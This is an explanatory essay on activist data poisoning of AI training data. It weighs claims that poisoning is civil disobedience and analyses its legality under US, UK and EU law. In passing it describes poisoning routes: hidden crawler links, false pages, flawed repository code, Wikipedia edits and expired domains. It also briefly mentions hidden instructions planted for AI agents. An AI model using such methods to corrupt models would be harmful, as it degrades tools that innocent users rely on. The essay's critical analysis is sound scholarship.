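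TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a greater risk to systems inside hospitals, banks and government agencies. These often learn from narrower data with fewer security checks, so a given amount of poison could have more effect. But some of them don't use data from the open web, and Poison Fountain poses little threat to those. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that when medical tools retrieve documents, malicious instructions hidden in those documents are in many cases a more pressing danger than poisoned training data.

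Small and open developers would have more trouble with poisoning than the companies the campaign most dislikes. DFRLab says these developers are more likely to build on public archives and less likely to filter them rigorously. Developers who publish their filters also let attackers test poison against those filters in advance. Graf and colleagues add that groups training models in languages other than English may be especially vulnerable, because a smaller body of text is easier to saturate. Hurting these developers could leave users with fewer alternatives to the biggest companies.

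Researchers who use public archives to study the web, or to build datasets that others can inspect, would also have to remove the poisoned text. So far, Common Crawl has only about 4,900 known documents containing output from poisoning tools. These researchers were already losing material to restrictions on crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites a finding that over 28 percent of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully off limits to crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

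Some supporters of poisoning, such as HotGarbage in the January thread, see damage to AI's reputation as the goal. On this view, people are safer if they stop believing chatbots than if they believe them too easily. Ford, the Monash lecturer, expects people to rely less on AI for information as the web fills with machine-written text.

This reply works better for r/poisonai than for Poison Fountain. A search tool's claim that the president has died of rabies is obviously wrong, so it discredits the tool, and few people will come to harm by believing it. Users of a subtly wrong program learn nothing about AI's reliability unless they discover the error, and Poison Fountain's errors are most useful to the campaign when they are hard to discover. Lower trust may not change behavior much either, since many Americans already use AI for research without trusting it much.

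## The Monash argument that data poisoning can be civil disobedience

The Monash researchers who asked whether data poisoning could be civil disobedience also saw that it could hurt people who rely on chatbots. Two are senior lecturers, one in sociology and gender studies and the other in data science and AI, and the third is a research fellow in criminology. They wrote a short article for general readers, so they left out some steps a philosopher would want.

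### The argument in five steps

Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026) republishes the full article. The argument amounts to this:

1. Practices that the law allows can cause serious injustice.
2. People can then be justified in breaking the law to resist them.
3. AI companies, acting with the state's approval, may be violating rights to privacy, copyright, secure work, a good education, and social and sexual safety.
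4. Data poisoning is a way to resist those companies.
5. Data poisoning may therefore be justified as civil disobedience.

The first two premises are easy to accept, since racial segregation on Alabama's buses was once legal. The third is more doubtful because it covers very different complaints. An artist can point to pictures that a company has already copied, but the mass unemployment that the researchers also mention is a prediction. They cite a claim that generative AI threatens a British creative sector that is worth £124.6 billion and provides more than 2.4 million jobs, but those figures seem to describe the whole sector rather than the expected losses.

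The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise, which the researchers defend least. A good reason to resist doesn't justify every method of resisting. Their case for data poisoning as a method rests mainly on comparisons with Rosa Parks and workplace sabotage.

### Rosa Parks and salt in the sugar

Parks refused to sit at the back of a bus in Alabama, and tens of thousands of Black residents then boycotted the buses for 13 months. Parks broke the segregation rule openly, and her refusal did no harm to the other passengers. The boycotters stopped paying to ride the buses but didn't tamper with them. The closest equivalent to the boycott in AI would be to stop using chatbots or supplying data, which is a different tactic from poisoning.

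Sabotage at work is a better match. The researchers mention hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls and farm workers who broke machinery. A broken machine costs the farm's owner money immediately, but salt in the sugar affects guests first and hurts the hotel only if they complain or stop coming. Poisoned training data works like the salt, because a model's users get the bad answers and the company suffers only if they notice. Bad answers can take much longer to notice than salt, since a programmer might use a wrong constant for months.

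The researchers raise a similar objection themselves. They think people trust AI too much and would keep trusting it after poisoning made its answers worse, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to fight. Americans may be more skeptical than that, judging by Quinnipiac's polling, but a skeptical user who copies the code anyway gets the same bug. The researchers don't answer the objection. They conclude that poisoning can be an "ethically complex strategy" and that history may vindicate some of the people who do it.

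### What Rawls required

The researchers support their argument by quoting the American philosopher John Rawls, who calls civil disobedience one of the "stabilising devices" of a constitutional system. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he adds that it strengthens just institutions when people use it with restraint and good judgment.

Rawls defined civil disobedience narrowly, as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political act that breaks the law, usually to change a law or government policy. A public act is open and gives fair notice. Protesters also accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general and helps convince others that they are sincere. Nonviolence rules out acts likely to injure anyone. A political act appeals to principles of justice that the community shares, so self-interest alone is not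 enough. Protesters may break a different law from the one they object to, as when someone trespasses to oppose a foreign war.

An act can meet this definition and still be wrong. Rawls set three conditions for justifying one:

1. The injustice is serious and clear, preferably a violation of basic liberties or of equal opportunity.
2. People have already made normal political appeals in good faith, without success.
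3. If many groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they hold back enough that their combined actions don't cause serious disorder.

Protesters must also consider possible injury to innocent people, but Rawls didn't say how much injury would be too much.

The first condition excludes much of the Monash list. Rawls left most economic disputes to ordinary politics because judging them requires statistics and predictions about which reasonable people disagree, such as forecasts of how AI will affect jobs. A privacy violation is closer to the kind of wrong that would qualify.

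### An artist, a site owner and Poison Fountain

The table applies these tests to three cases. One is an imaginary site owner who sends false pages only to crawlers that ignore her robots.txt file, and who explains this in a signed notice on her site.

| Rawls's test | Artist who cloaks her own pictures | Site owner who openly misleads crawlers | Poison Fountain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Only if she announces it | Yes | The service is public, but its founders are anonymous |
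| Nonviolent | Yes | Yes | No physical force, but a stated wish to do damage |
| Conscientious | Usually | Yes | Nobody can check |
| Political | Rarely | If she appeals to a shared principle | Barely |
| Unlawful | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| Aimed at law or policy | No | If she asks for a change | No |
| Serious and clear injustice | Arguable | Arguable | No, a disputed prediction |
| Normal appeals have failed | Partly | Partly | No |
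| Tolerable if every group with a similar grievance did it | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Risk to innocent people | Little | Some | High if it works |

The artist is not engaged in civil disobedience, mostly because her act is too mild. Altering her own pictures probably breaks no law, and she needs no special justification. Nor do people who run their photographs through Silverer, the police-backed tool. The fact that she gains from protecting her work shouldn't count against her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* notes that many of the most famous protesters belonged to the groups whose rights they defended.

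T.J. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, had earlier defended data poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. That defense works best for Glaze, because an artist who chooses Nightshade also has to consider everyone else who uses the model.

The site owner has the best claim to be practising civil disobedience. Her robots.txt file gives fair warning, and a company can avoid the false pages by respecting it. The warning doesn't undermine her protest, because a company that reads it and stays away has done what she asked. This answers some philosophers' objection that requiring advance notice lets the authorities stop a protest before it starts. It is unclear whether she breaks any law, but Rawls could accept that as long as she would continue after a court ruled against her.

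Her act becomes political only if she wants more than to be left alone, for example if she campaigns for a law that makes robots.txt binding. Even then, the false pages are hard to justify. She could waste a crawler's time with true facts, as Cloudflare's maze does, without the risk of a model learning something false. She would also struggle to show that ordinary appeals have failed, because she can still go to court. Landymore noted in January that the collection of training data had already led to numerous copyright lawsuits.

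Poison Fountain fails most of the tests, and its aim is the clearest failure. Rawls had in mind people who try to persuade a majority to change the law, while Poison Fountain's founders have given up on regulation and ask website owners to help them do damage. The Register's source, whom Landymore quotes, warned that the situation was escalating "in a way the public is not generally aware of", whereas a civil disobedient would want the public to know.

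The founders' anonymity adds to the problem. In Rawls's view, people who act openly give others a reason to believe that they are sincere. Some Hacker News readers suspected a financial motive, and nobody can confirm or rule that out without knowing who the founders are.

The founders' best reply is that extinction is a special case. Rawls allowed that some wrongs may be so extreme that people need not try legal means first, and a clear threat to everyone's life ought to qualify. But this threat isn't clear enough for experts to agree on it, and a large majority of Americans wanted independent safety standards in 2026, so the public was far from indifferent. The reply would also be stronger if poisoning could stop the technology, but the group itself seems to doubt that it can.

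An act that fails these tests isn't necessarily wrong, and Rawls accepted that militant action is sometimes justified. In his account, militants reject the existing political system, try to force change instead of appealing to the majority's sense of justice, and may try to escape punishment. Poison Fountain resembles militant action more than civil disobedience, although its founders object to a technology rather than to a political system.

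### Looser definitions

Many philosophers now find this definition too narrow. Kimberley Brownlee's *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden* defends a broader one, in which civil disobedience is a constrained, conscientious and communicative breach of law. Snowden secretly took classified documents about American surveillance programs and leaked them to newspapers in 2013, but then came forward and tried to justify the leak in public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including Brownlee, think civil disobedience can be covert and anonymous at first if the people involved take responsibility afterward.

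The site owner passes this test easily, if her act is illegal at all. Poison Fountain's founders communicate a message, and they could still come forward as Snowden did. They would have more trouble showing constraint. In a shorter piece on Snowden, Brownlee stresses self-restraint and a willingness to take personal risks. Poison Fountain's server sends flawed material to anyone who requests it, and people on the campaign's forum wanted to reach a terabyte a day.

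Another philosopher, Robin Celikates, has a still broader definition, which Delmas (2018) quotes and criticizes in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?*. It covers anonymous groups, pranks and even some violence, as long as the protest is civil rather than military. Poison Fountain doesn't fit even this definition well, because its founders ask for help with a "war effort". They may only be exaggerating, but people who want to be seen as civil protesters don't usually describe themselves as fighting a war.

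Disobedience can also pressure opponents instead of persuading them. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote that direct action should create a crisis that leads to negotiation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as evidence that nonviolent protest can be coercive. Data poisoning could work this way if its organizers made a demand, such as payment for training data, and promised to stop once companies met it. Poison Fountain's stated purpose is to do damage, which leaves companies with nothing to negotiate.

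### When sabotage might be justified

Candice Delmas prefers to keep the existing definition of civil disobedience. In her view, most hacktivism (the principled but unauthorized use of computers) falls outside it, and the useful question is when hacktivism might be justified anyway. She also thinks Rawls's rules suit a fairly just society where people can protest in the street. The internet has no equivalent public space, and companies control what people can say there. Someone who criticizes a company on a personal blog is unlikely to be heard, so protesters who want to be noticed may have to trespass on the company's own site.

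That excuse helps some hackers more than it helps poisoners. A group that floods a company's website with traffic has to interfere with someone else's system, but a site owner can protest on her own property because crawlers visit her pages uninvited.

Much of what Poison Fountain does, assuming it is illegal, fits Delmas's description of digital vigilantism. Digital vigilantes are motivated by justice or the good of the community, don't answer to the state, and use computers to prevent or punish what they see as wrongdoing. Delmas thinks their actions are mostly unjustified, with possible exceptions for those that don't endanger or unfairly intimidate particular people, target a real wrongdoer, and deal with something the authorities can't be expected to stop.

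Delmas applies this to two operations by the hacker collective Anonymous. In Operation Payback, its members attacked the websites of companies that had blocked donations to WikiLeaks. Delmas thinks this could be justified, since it put no one at risk of harm, destroyed no data and was clearly a protest. In the other operation, Anonymous exposed the creator of a "revenge pornography" site. He was a legitimate target, but the exposure put him at risk of mob violence, and there was every reason to expect the authorities to pursue him, as they did.

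Poison Fountain is harder to justify as civil disobedience than Operation Payback. A website recovers soon after the traffic flood stops, while a company might have to retrain a model to remove the effects of poisoned data. Poisoned code could also harm innocent users, and the campaign makes no exception for developers who pay for all their data. The site owner's protest is easier to justify because she targets a crawler that ignored her, and the police are unlikely to investigate it. Her case would be stronger if the pages she gave the crawler weren't false.

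The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "uncivil disobedience" as a general term for principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. The term covers tree-spiking, in which environmentalists hammer metal spikes into trees to prevent logging. Like Poison Fountain's founders, people who spike trees care more about obstructing an activity than about sending a message. A spike can injure whoever saws the trunk, so the two tactics pose a similar risk to third parties.

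Obstruction can be worthwhile even if it only causes a delay. The same encyclopedia entry mentions tree-hugging, which can protect a forest for a while without ending logging. This supports the argument by some of Poison Fountain's defenders that poisoning could delay AI development. But nobody has shown that poisoning has delayed any model.

### Obfuscation and the right to mislead

In *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defend obfuscation, a tactic much closer to data poisoning than a sit-in is. People produce misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse whoever is collecting it, or just to make the good data harder to separate from the bad. They argue that people can't simply refuse to give up data, because too much of ordinary life requires it. One example of obfuscation is AdNauseam, a program that clicks on every advertisement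 in a person's browser, which makes the record of clicks useless. In *Sand in the Information Society Machine*, Züger, Milan and Tanczer (2015) use the related idea of friction to explain digital civil disobedience.

This is a good defense for the artist and a fair one for the site owner, since neither can easily publish anything without letting crawlers copy it. It is a weaker defense for Poison Fountain. People usually obfuscate to hide something about themselves, but the service's invented code doesn't hide anyone's information. Obfuscation also attracts sympathy because weak people use it against powerful ones. If the founders work for major AI companies, as they claim, they have more power than most people who use obfuscation.

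Obfuscation has limits even where it is justified. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the Yale Law Journal, calls it a "weapon of the weak" that can provide only second-best privacy. Good rules and well-designed systems would be better. Cloaking is also second-best, because a law requiring consent would protect even artists who have never heard of Glaze.

A protest can mislead a machine and still be visible to people. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes a group who protest police use of facial recognition by wearing makeup designed to trick it. People on the street can see the protest whether or not the makeup fools a camera. Poison Fountain's volunteers, by contrast, use links that human visitors never see.

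*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper from the same month as the Monash article, also presents data poisoning as a response to unequal ownership of data, exploitation and violations of privacy. But it recommends "a state of mind, not vigilantism" and warns against inventing a faceless enemy to crusade against.

### Data strikes and other open tactics

People can also use their data to put pressure on companies without deceiving anyone. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, compared poisoning with data strikes, in which people withhold or delete their data, and with giving data to a competitor they prefer:

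| | Data strike | Data poisoning | Giving data to a competitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty of taking part | Moderate | Higher | Lower |
| Legal and ethical problems | Lower | Higher | Moderate |
| Effect of a small group | Small | Potentially huge | Potentially large |
| Main weakness | Strikers often get a worse service | Companies develop defenses | The competitor may fail anyway |

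The high rating for small groups of poisoners doesn't carry over well to language models. Vincent and colleagues based it partly on experiments in which poison made up as much as 3 percent of a training set. Even for a small model like SmolLM3, 3 percent would be 336 billion tokens, far more than a small group could expect to get past the filters.

They also point out that poisoning becomes a data strike if the company detects the bad data and deletes it. That would suit an artist who wanted her pictures left out, but it would achieve very little for Poison Fountain, because nobody loses anything when its generated code is deleted.

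Data strikes need many participants, since a company with plenty of data loses little when a few people withdraw theirs. They also can't remove what a model has already learned without help from the law. Vincent and colleagues mention, for example, that in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete both its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models trained on them.

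Without organizing, site owners have already done something like a data strike by putting many of the sources in C4 off limits to crawlers. This method is open and honest, and it resembles the Montgomery bus boycott much more closely than poisoning does, but it depends on crawlers obeying the restrictions.

Employees can also organize against their company's projects. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a revolt by Google's staff over Project Maven, a contract with the Pentagon to analyze drone footage with AI. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. If Poison Fountain's founders really are industry insiders, they could try to do the same with their colleagues. They would risk their jobs, but Rawls thought that protesters have to make some sacrifice to convince others that they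 are serious.

The same study includes Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike against Anthropic over the race to build AGI, AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Philosophers disagree about whether a hunger strike counts as nonviolent, but a hunger striker chooses to bear the suffering himself, whereas data poisoning imposes it on users without their consent.

### A reply from Poland

Few people seem to have published responses to the Monash article. The main exception is Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026), a Polish blog post from October 22. Wilkowski describes the comparison with Rosa Parks, but finds it hard to see data poisoning or prompt hijacking as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of AI-generated content online.

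The main objection to these methods is that they don't work well enough. Cloaking tools protect only artists who know about them, and copyists can get around them. Hijacking a chatbot user's prompts affects only that user, and only until the company fixes the weakness. Wilkowski adds that taking over other people's applications would hardly belong to the tradition of civil protest. AI threatens creative workers because it is becoming more useful, and neither method makes it less useful in general. To be effective enough, an attack would have to make AI useless for at least its most critical purposes. Wilkowski sees attacks on training data as one attempt to do that.

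This is fair criticism of cloaking, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who wants poisoning to be both effective and justified. An attack that made AI useless for critical work would hurt the people who relied on it, so it would be much harder to defend than a cloaked picture, but an attack too weak to hurt them would give companies little reason to change. The site owner can partly avoid this difficulty, because an open protest can win support without damaging any model, just as Parks's protest didn't have to put any buses out of service.

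## Whether data poisoning is legal

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor or AI company appears to have taken an activist to court for poisoning training data. Whether the practice is legal therefore depends on how judges would apply laws written with hackers in mind. In Stuff, the Monash researchers write only that criminal penalties may apply under American or British law, that the EU's AI Act requires measures against poisoning, and that interfering with a model would probably breach AI companies' terms of service.

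Whether data poisoning is legal depends largely on how someone delivers the poisoned data. To make AI models worse, a site owner might publish false pages for crawlers to copy, a programmer might upload flawed code to a public repository, and an editor might plant false facts in Wikipedia.

### The American offense of causing damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA, 18 U.S.C. § 1030) is the main US law against hacking. Most of its offenses involve getting into a computer without permission, which none of the three has to do. The best-known offense, obtaining information through unauthorized access, fits especially badly because a poisoner supplies information.

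Subsection (a)(5)(A) doesn't require access. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Almost any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer, including many outside the United States.

**Transmission.** When a crawler requests a page, the owner's server sends it, and "information" is broad enough to cover a false sentence. It is less clear that the owner causes the transmission. Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, discusses the same problem in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article about hidden instructions that people plant on web pages for AI agents. The person planting the instructions knowingly puts them on a page, but they reach another computer only because an agent reads them. A defense based on that point would be weak for someone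 who hides links so that crawlers will follow them.

An old case also suggests that people can be held legally responsible for automatic steps they set in motion. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program copied itself across university, government and military computers without further direction. But Morris's program spread itself to those computers, whereas a crawler has to come and take a poisoned page.

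**Authorization.** Under this provision, only the damage has to be unauthorized. A company that sends out a crawler agrees to receive pages, but hardly to have its model damaged. The nearest precedent may be *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union*, in which a union's supporters flooded a homebuilder with calls and emails during a labor dispute. Anyone may email a company, yet in 2011 an appeals court let the builder's claim under this provision proceed. The messages had disrupted the builder's business, though, which is much easier to prove than a slight decline in a model's performance.

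**Damage.** The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A false page leaves the rest of a dataset untouched, and a company that crawls the open web must expect to collect many errors. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues thought that poisoning could plausibly violate the CFAA, and gave the example of an experiment in which poisoned health data changed the recommended doses for a tenth of patients by 359 percent. They were less sure about systems with open-ended purposes, and asked at what point such a system counts as damaged. That question applies especially to general chatbots.

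*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) went further and called poisoning a prima facie violation, meaning one that stands unless the defendant rebuts it. But the paper was considering a customer who feeds bad inputs to a service that learns from its users, as trolls did to Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. The conclusion may not apply to the site owner, because the company fetches the data from her site instead of receiving it from her directly.

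A prosecutor would also have to prove that the defendant's pages caused the damage. A backdoor trigger that appears only in one person's documents would point back to that person, but tracing a general decline in a model's performance to one volunteer's pages among trillions of tokens would be close to impossible.

Failing to cause damage isn't a complete defense, because the statute also covers attempts and conspiracies. The maximum sentence for a first offense depends on the harm, and for most attempts a court considers the harm that success would have caused:

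| Harm | Maximum sentence |
| --- | --- |
| None of the harms below | 1 year |
| For example, $5,000 in losses within a year, damage to 10 protected computers, or impaired medical care | 10 years |
| Serious bodily injury, caused knowingly or recklessly | 20 years |
| Death, caused knowingly or recklessly | Life |

Losses include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, so a company that had to retrain a large model would quickly exceed $5,000. The company could also sue for compensation within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

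The site owner might argue that her pages are speech. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) accepts that some manipulation of AI may be protected speech, although he argues that tricking a chatbot past its restrictions can be unauthorized access. The speech argument would be stronger for a satirical page that people can read than for one that only crawlers are meant to find. Kilovaty's theory probably wouldn't apply to her, because it requires someone to get past a restriction in the code, and legal scholars distinguish a real barrier from a "speed bump". A curation filter that accepts nonsense if its paragraphs end with periods looks like a speed bump.

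### Section 3 of the British act

Section 3 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is easier to violate in some respects. A person commits the offense by doing an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, knowing it is unauthorized, and either intending to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or being reckless about whether the act will do so. The maximum sentence is 10 years.

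The prosecution doesn't have to prove actual impairment, the hardest part of the American case. "Reliability" also describes well what a dataset loses when false pages are added. And a volunteer who relayed Poison Fountain's output without caring what it did could be reckless, whereas the American provision requires intent to cause damage.

The site owner's best defense is consent. Under the act, doing something to a computer is unauthorized if the person isn't responsible for the computer and doesn't have consent from anyone who is. She is responsible for her own server, and she could argue that the AI company consented to receive her pages when it sent a crawler to collect them.

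English judges have limited that kind of consent. In *DPP v Lennon*, a 2006 case about a teenager who had bombarded a former employer with emails, the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email didn't extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue the same about pages a site owner wrote to spoil a model. The owner could reply that the AI company wanted whatever was public, true or not. The prosecution would also have to prove that she knew she had no consent, so a sincere belief that companies crawl pages at their own risk might acquit her.

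The people who make poisoning tools could be liable too. Section 3A makes it a crime to supply a program or data intending it to be used in a section 3 offense, or believing that it is likely to be. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. This could apply to Poison Fountain's developer and the creators of its add-ons, but only if relaying the material is an offense. A prosecution would also need a link to Britain, such as a defendant or an affected computer there.

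### Comparing the three poisoners

| | Site owner | Programmer | Wikipedia editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer she puts the material on | Her own | The repository host's | Wikipedia's |
| Permission to put it there | Complete | Yes, within the host's terms | Anyone may edit, but not to deceive |
| How an AI company gets it | Its crawler requests the page | It downloads the repository | It crawls or downloads the articles |
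| Other people's data made less reliable at once | None | None | The article |

The editor has the weakest legal position. She changes other people's work on someone else's computer, so a British prosecutor could try to build a case on her edits to the article alone, whether or not any model learned from them. In practice, Wikipedia's volunteers undo bad edits and block the people who make them, and a prosecution over a few false sentences is very unlikely.

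The programmer has permission to upload files, and the files are her own. Her main risk may come from other programmers. If someone installs her code and it destroys their records, they can show direct harm much more easily than an AI company can. A clear warning in the repository would protect other programmers and help her defense, but it would also help AI developers filter the code out.

Whether developers have consented is less clear when a site has changed hands. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 percent of either of two such datasets for about $60 by buying expired domains. The buyer would own the sites and could publish anything on them. But the developers chose those addresses for what the previous owners had put there, so it would be harder to argue that they had consented to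 the new pictures.

### Why a public statement of intent matters

Prosecutors usually have to infer intent from what people did, but Poison Fountain's founders announced a wish to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which is very close to the language of the American statute. They could not easily claim that their errors were accidental or a joke. In Britain, it would not help them that they named no particular company, because under section 3 the intention need not relate to any particular computer or data.

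Even vaguer statements can be evidence of intent. In the *Pulte* case, the union had urged its members to "fight back", and the court took this as a sign that the union wanted, among other things, to slow down the builder's computers. Miasma's documentation also uses the phrase "fight back" to describe how the tool helps site owners, and it describes what Miasma sends as poisoned training data. Its sample hidden link for crawlers reads "Amazing high quality data here!" A volunteer who copied that line would struggle to deny meaning to mislead anyone. The documentation also makes users responsible for obeying the law and their hosting company's policies.

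A stated purpose can help a defendant as well. An artist who says she cloaks her pictures to keep them out of training is describing self-protection. Researchers also have some protection. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) cites a 2022 Justice Department policy under which federal prosecutors should decline CFAA cases over good-faith security research. The policy wouldn't cover people who say they want to do damage. For those who see poisoning as civil disobedience, being open about their aims might help justify the protest, but it would also make a conviction easier.

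Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 has directed the US attorney general to give priority to CFAA cases in which someone uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer, according to Cohen and colleagues. One Hacker News commenter said that a language model writes Poison Fountain's material. If so, the order might apply to the campaign, but it doesn't make anything illegal that was legal before. Cohen and colleagues noted in August that no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to the most advanced AI models.

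### What robots.txt and terms of service add

A robots.txt file has little legal force by itself. Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block* reports that some sites have strengthened their terms of use, which gives them grounds to sue crawler operators. But *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) observes that site owners only loosely enforce terms against scraping, because it isn't always clear when those terms are binding.

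The site owner's robots.txt file could still matter as evidence. If it told crawlers to stay out of the directory with the false pages, a company whose crawler went in anyway would have trouble arguing that she had lured it there. Her defense would be even stronger if her terms warned that pages in that directory might be false. Poison Fountain's own server gives no such warning, so its operator couldn't rely on one.

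A warning might not protect a site owner from all liability. American courts have long refused to let landowners protect empty buildings with spring guns, even against burglars. A false page is a much milder trap, but the principle that a trespasser keeps some rights could matter if the poisoned data later harmed a model's users. The site owner also has lawful remedies. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists copyright infringement and breach of contract among the claims scraping can lead to, though it adds that scraping is not inherently illegal in the United States.

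Bick (2024), a lawyer, describes poisoning more favorably, as a "legal self-help technique" for securing AI data and programs. But Bick's technique involves modifying an AI algorithm so that it produces specific errors, which is different from feeding false pages to another company's crawler. "Legal self-help" can also mean protecting one's rights without going to court, so the phrase doesn't necessarily mean the technique is lawful.

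The Monash researchers' point about AI companies' terms of service applies mainly to people who have accepted them. A site owner who has never had a ChatGPT account has no contract with OpenAI to break. The terms matter more for a customer who tries to poison a model through its chat window. The 2020 paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues discusses typical terms that forbid users to interfere with or disrupt the service. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether breaking such terms could also be a crime under the CFAA's rules on access. In 2021 the Supreme Court read those rules narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, so that they cover people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Since then, a customer who breaks the terms is more likely to lose an account or face a contract claim than to go to prison for unauthorized access.

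The programmer and the Wikipedia editor both use other people's platforms, so those platforms' rules bind them more directly. A repository host can delete the code and close the account without proving that any model was damaged, and long before a court could hear a case.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that developed them, to make those systems able to withstand attempts by unauthorized outsiders to alter how they work. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article does not forbid protesters from publishing false pages.

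It also covers fewer systems than the Monash article implies. High-risk systems include those built into certain regulated products and those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. A separate article of the act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, but doesn't mention data poisoning.

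Article 15 also did not apply when the Monash article appeared. In April 2026 it was due to take effect for Annex III systems on August 2, but the Council of the EU adopted amendments on June 29, according to Lynx Legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which analyzed the proposal before its adoption, found that it changed the timing of Articles 9 to 15 but not their content.

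A company's duty to defend itself wouldn't make an attack on it lawful. Khanna gives the American example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form. The attack is illegal, but in 2003 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers against it. In the EU, each country's computer crime laws determine whether poisoning training data is a crime.
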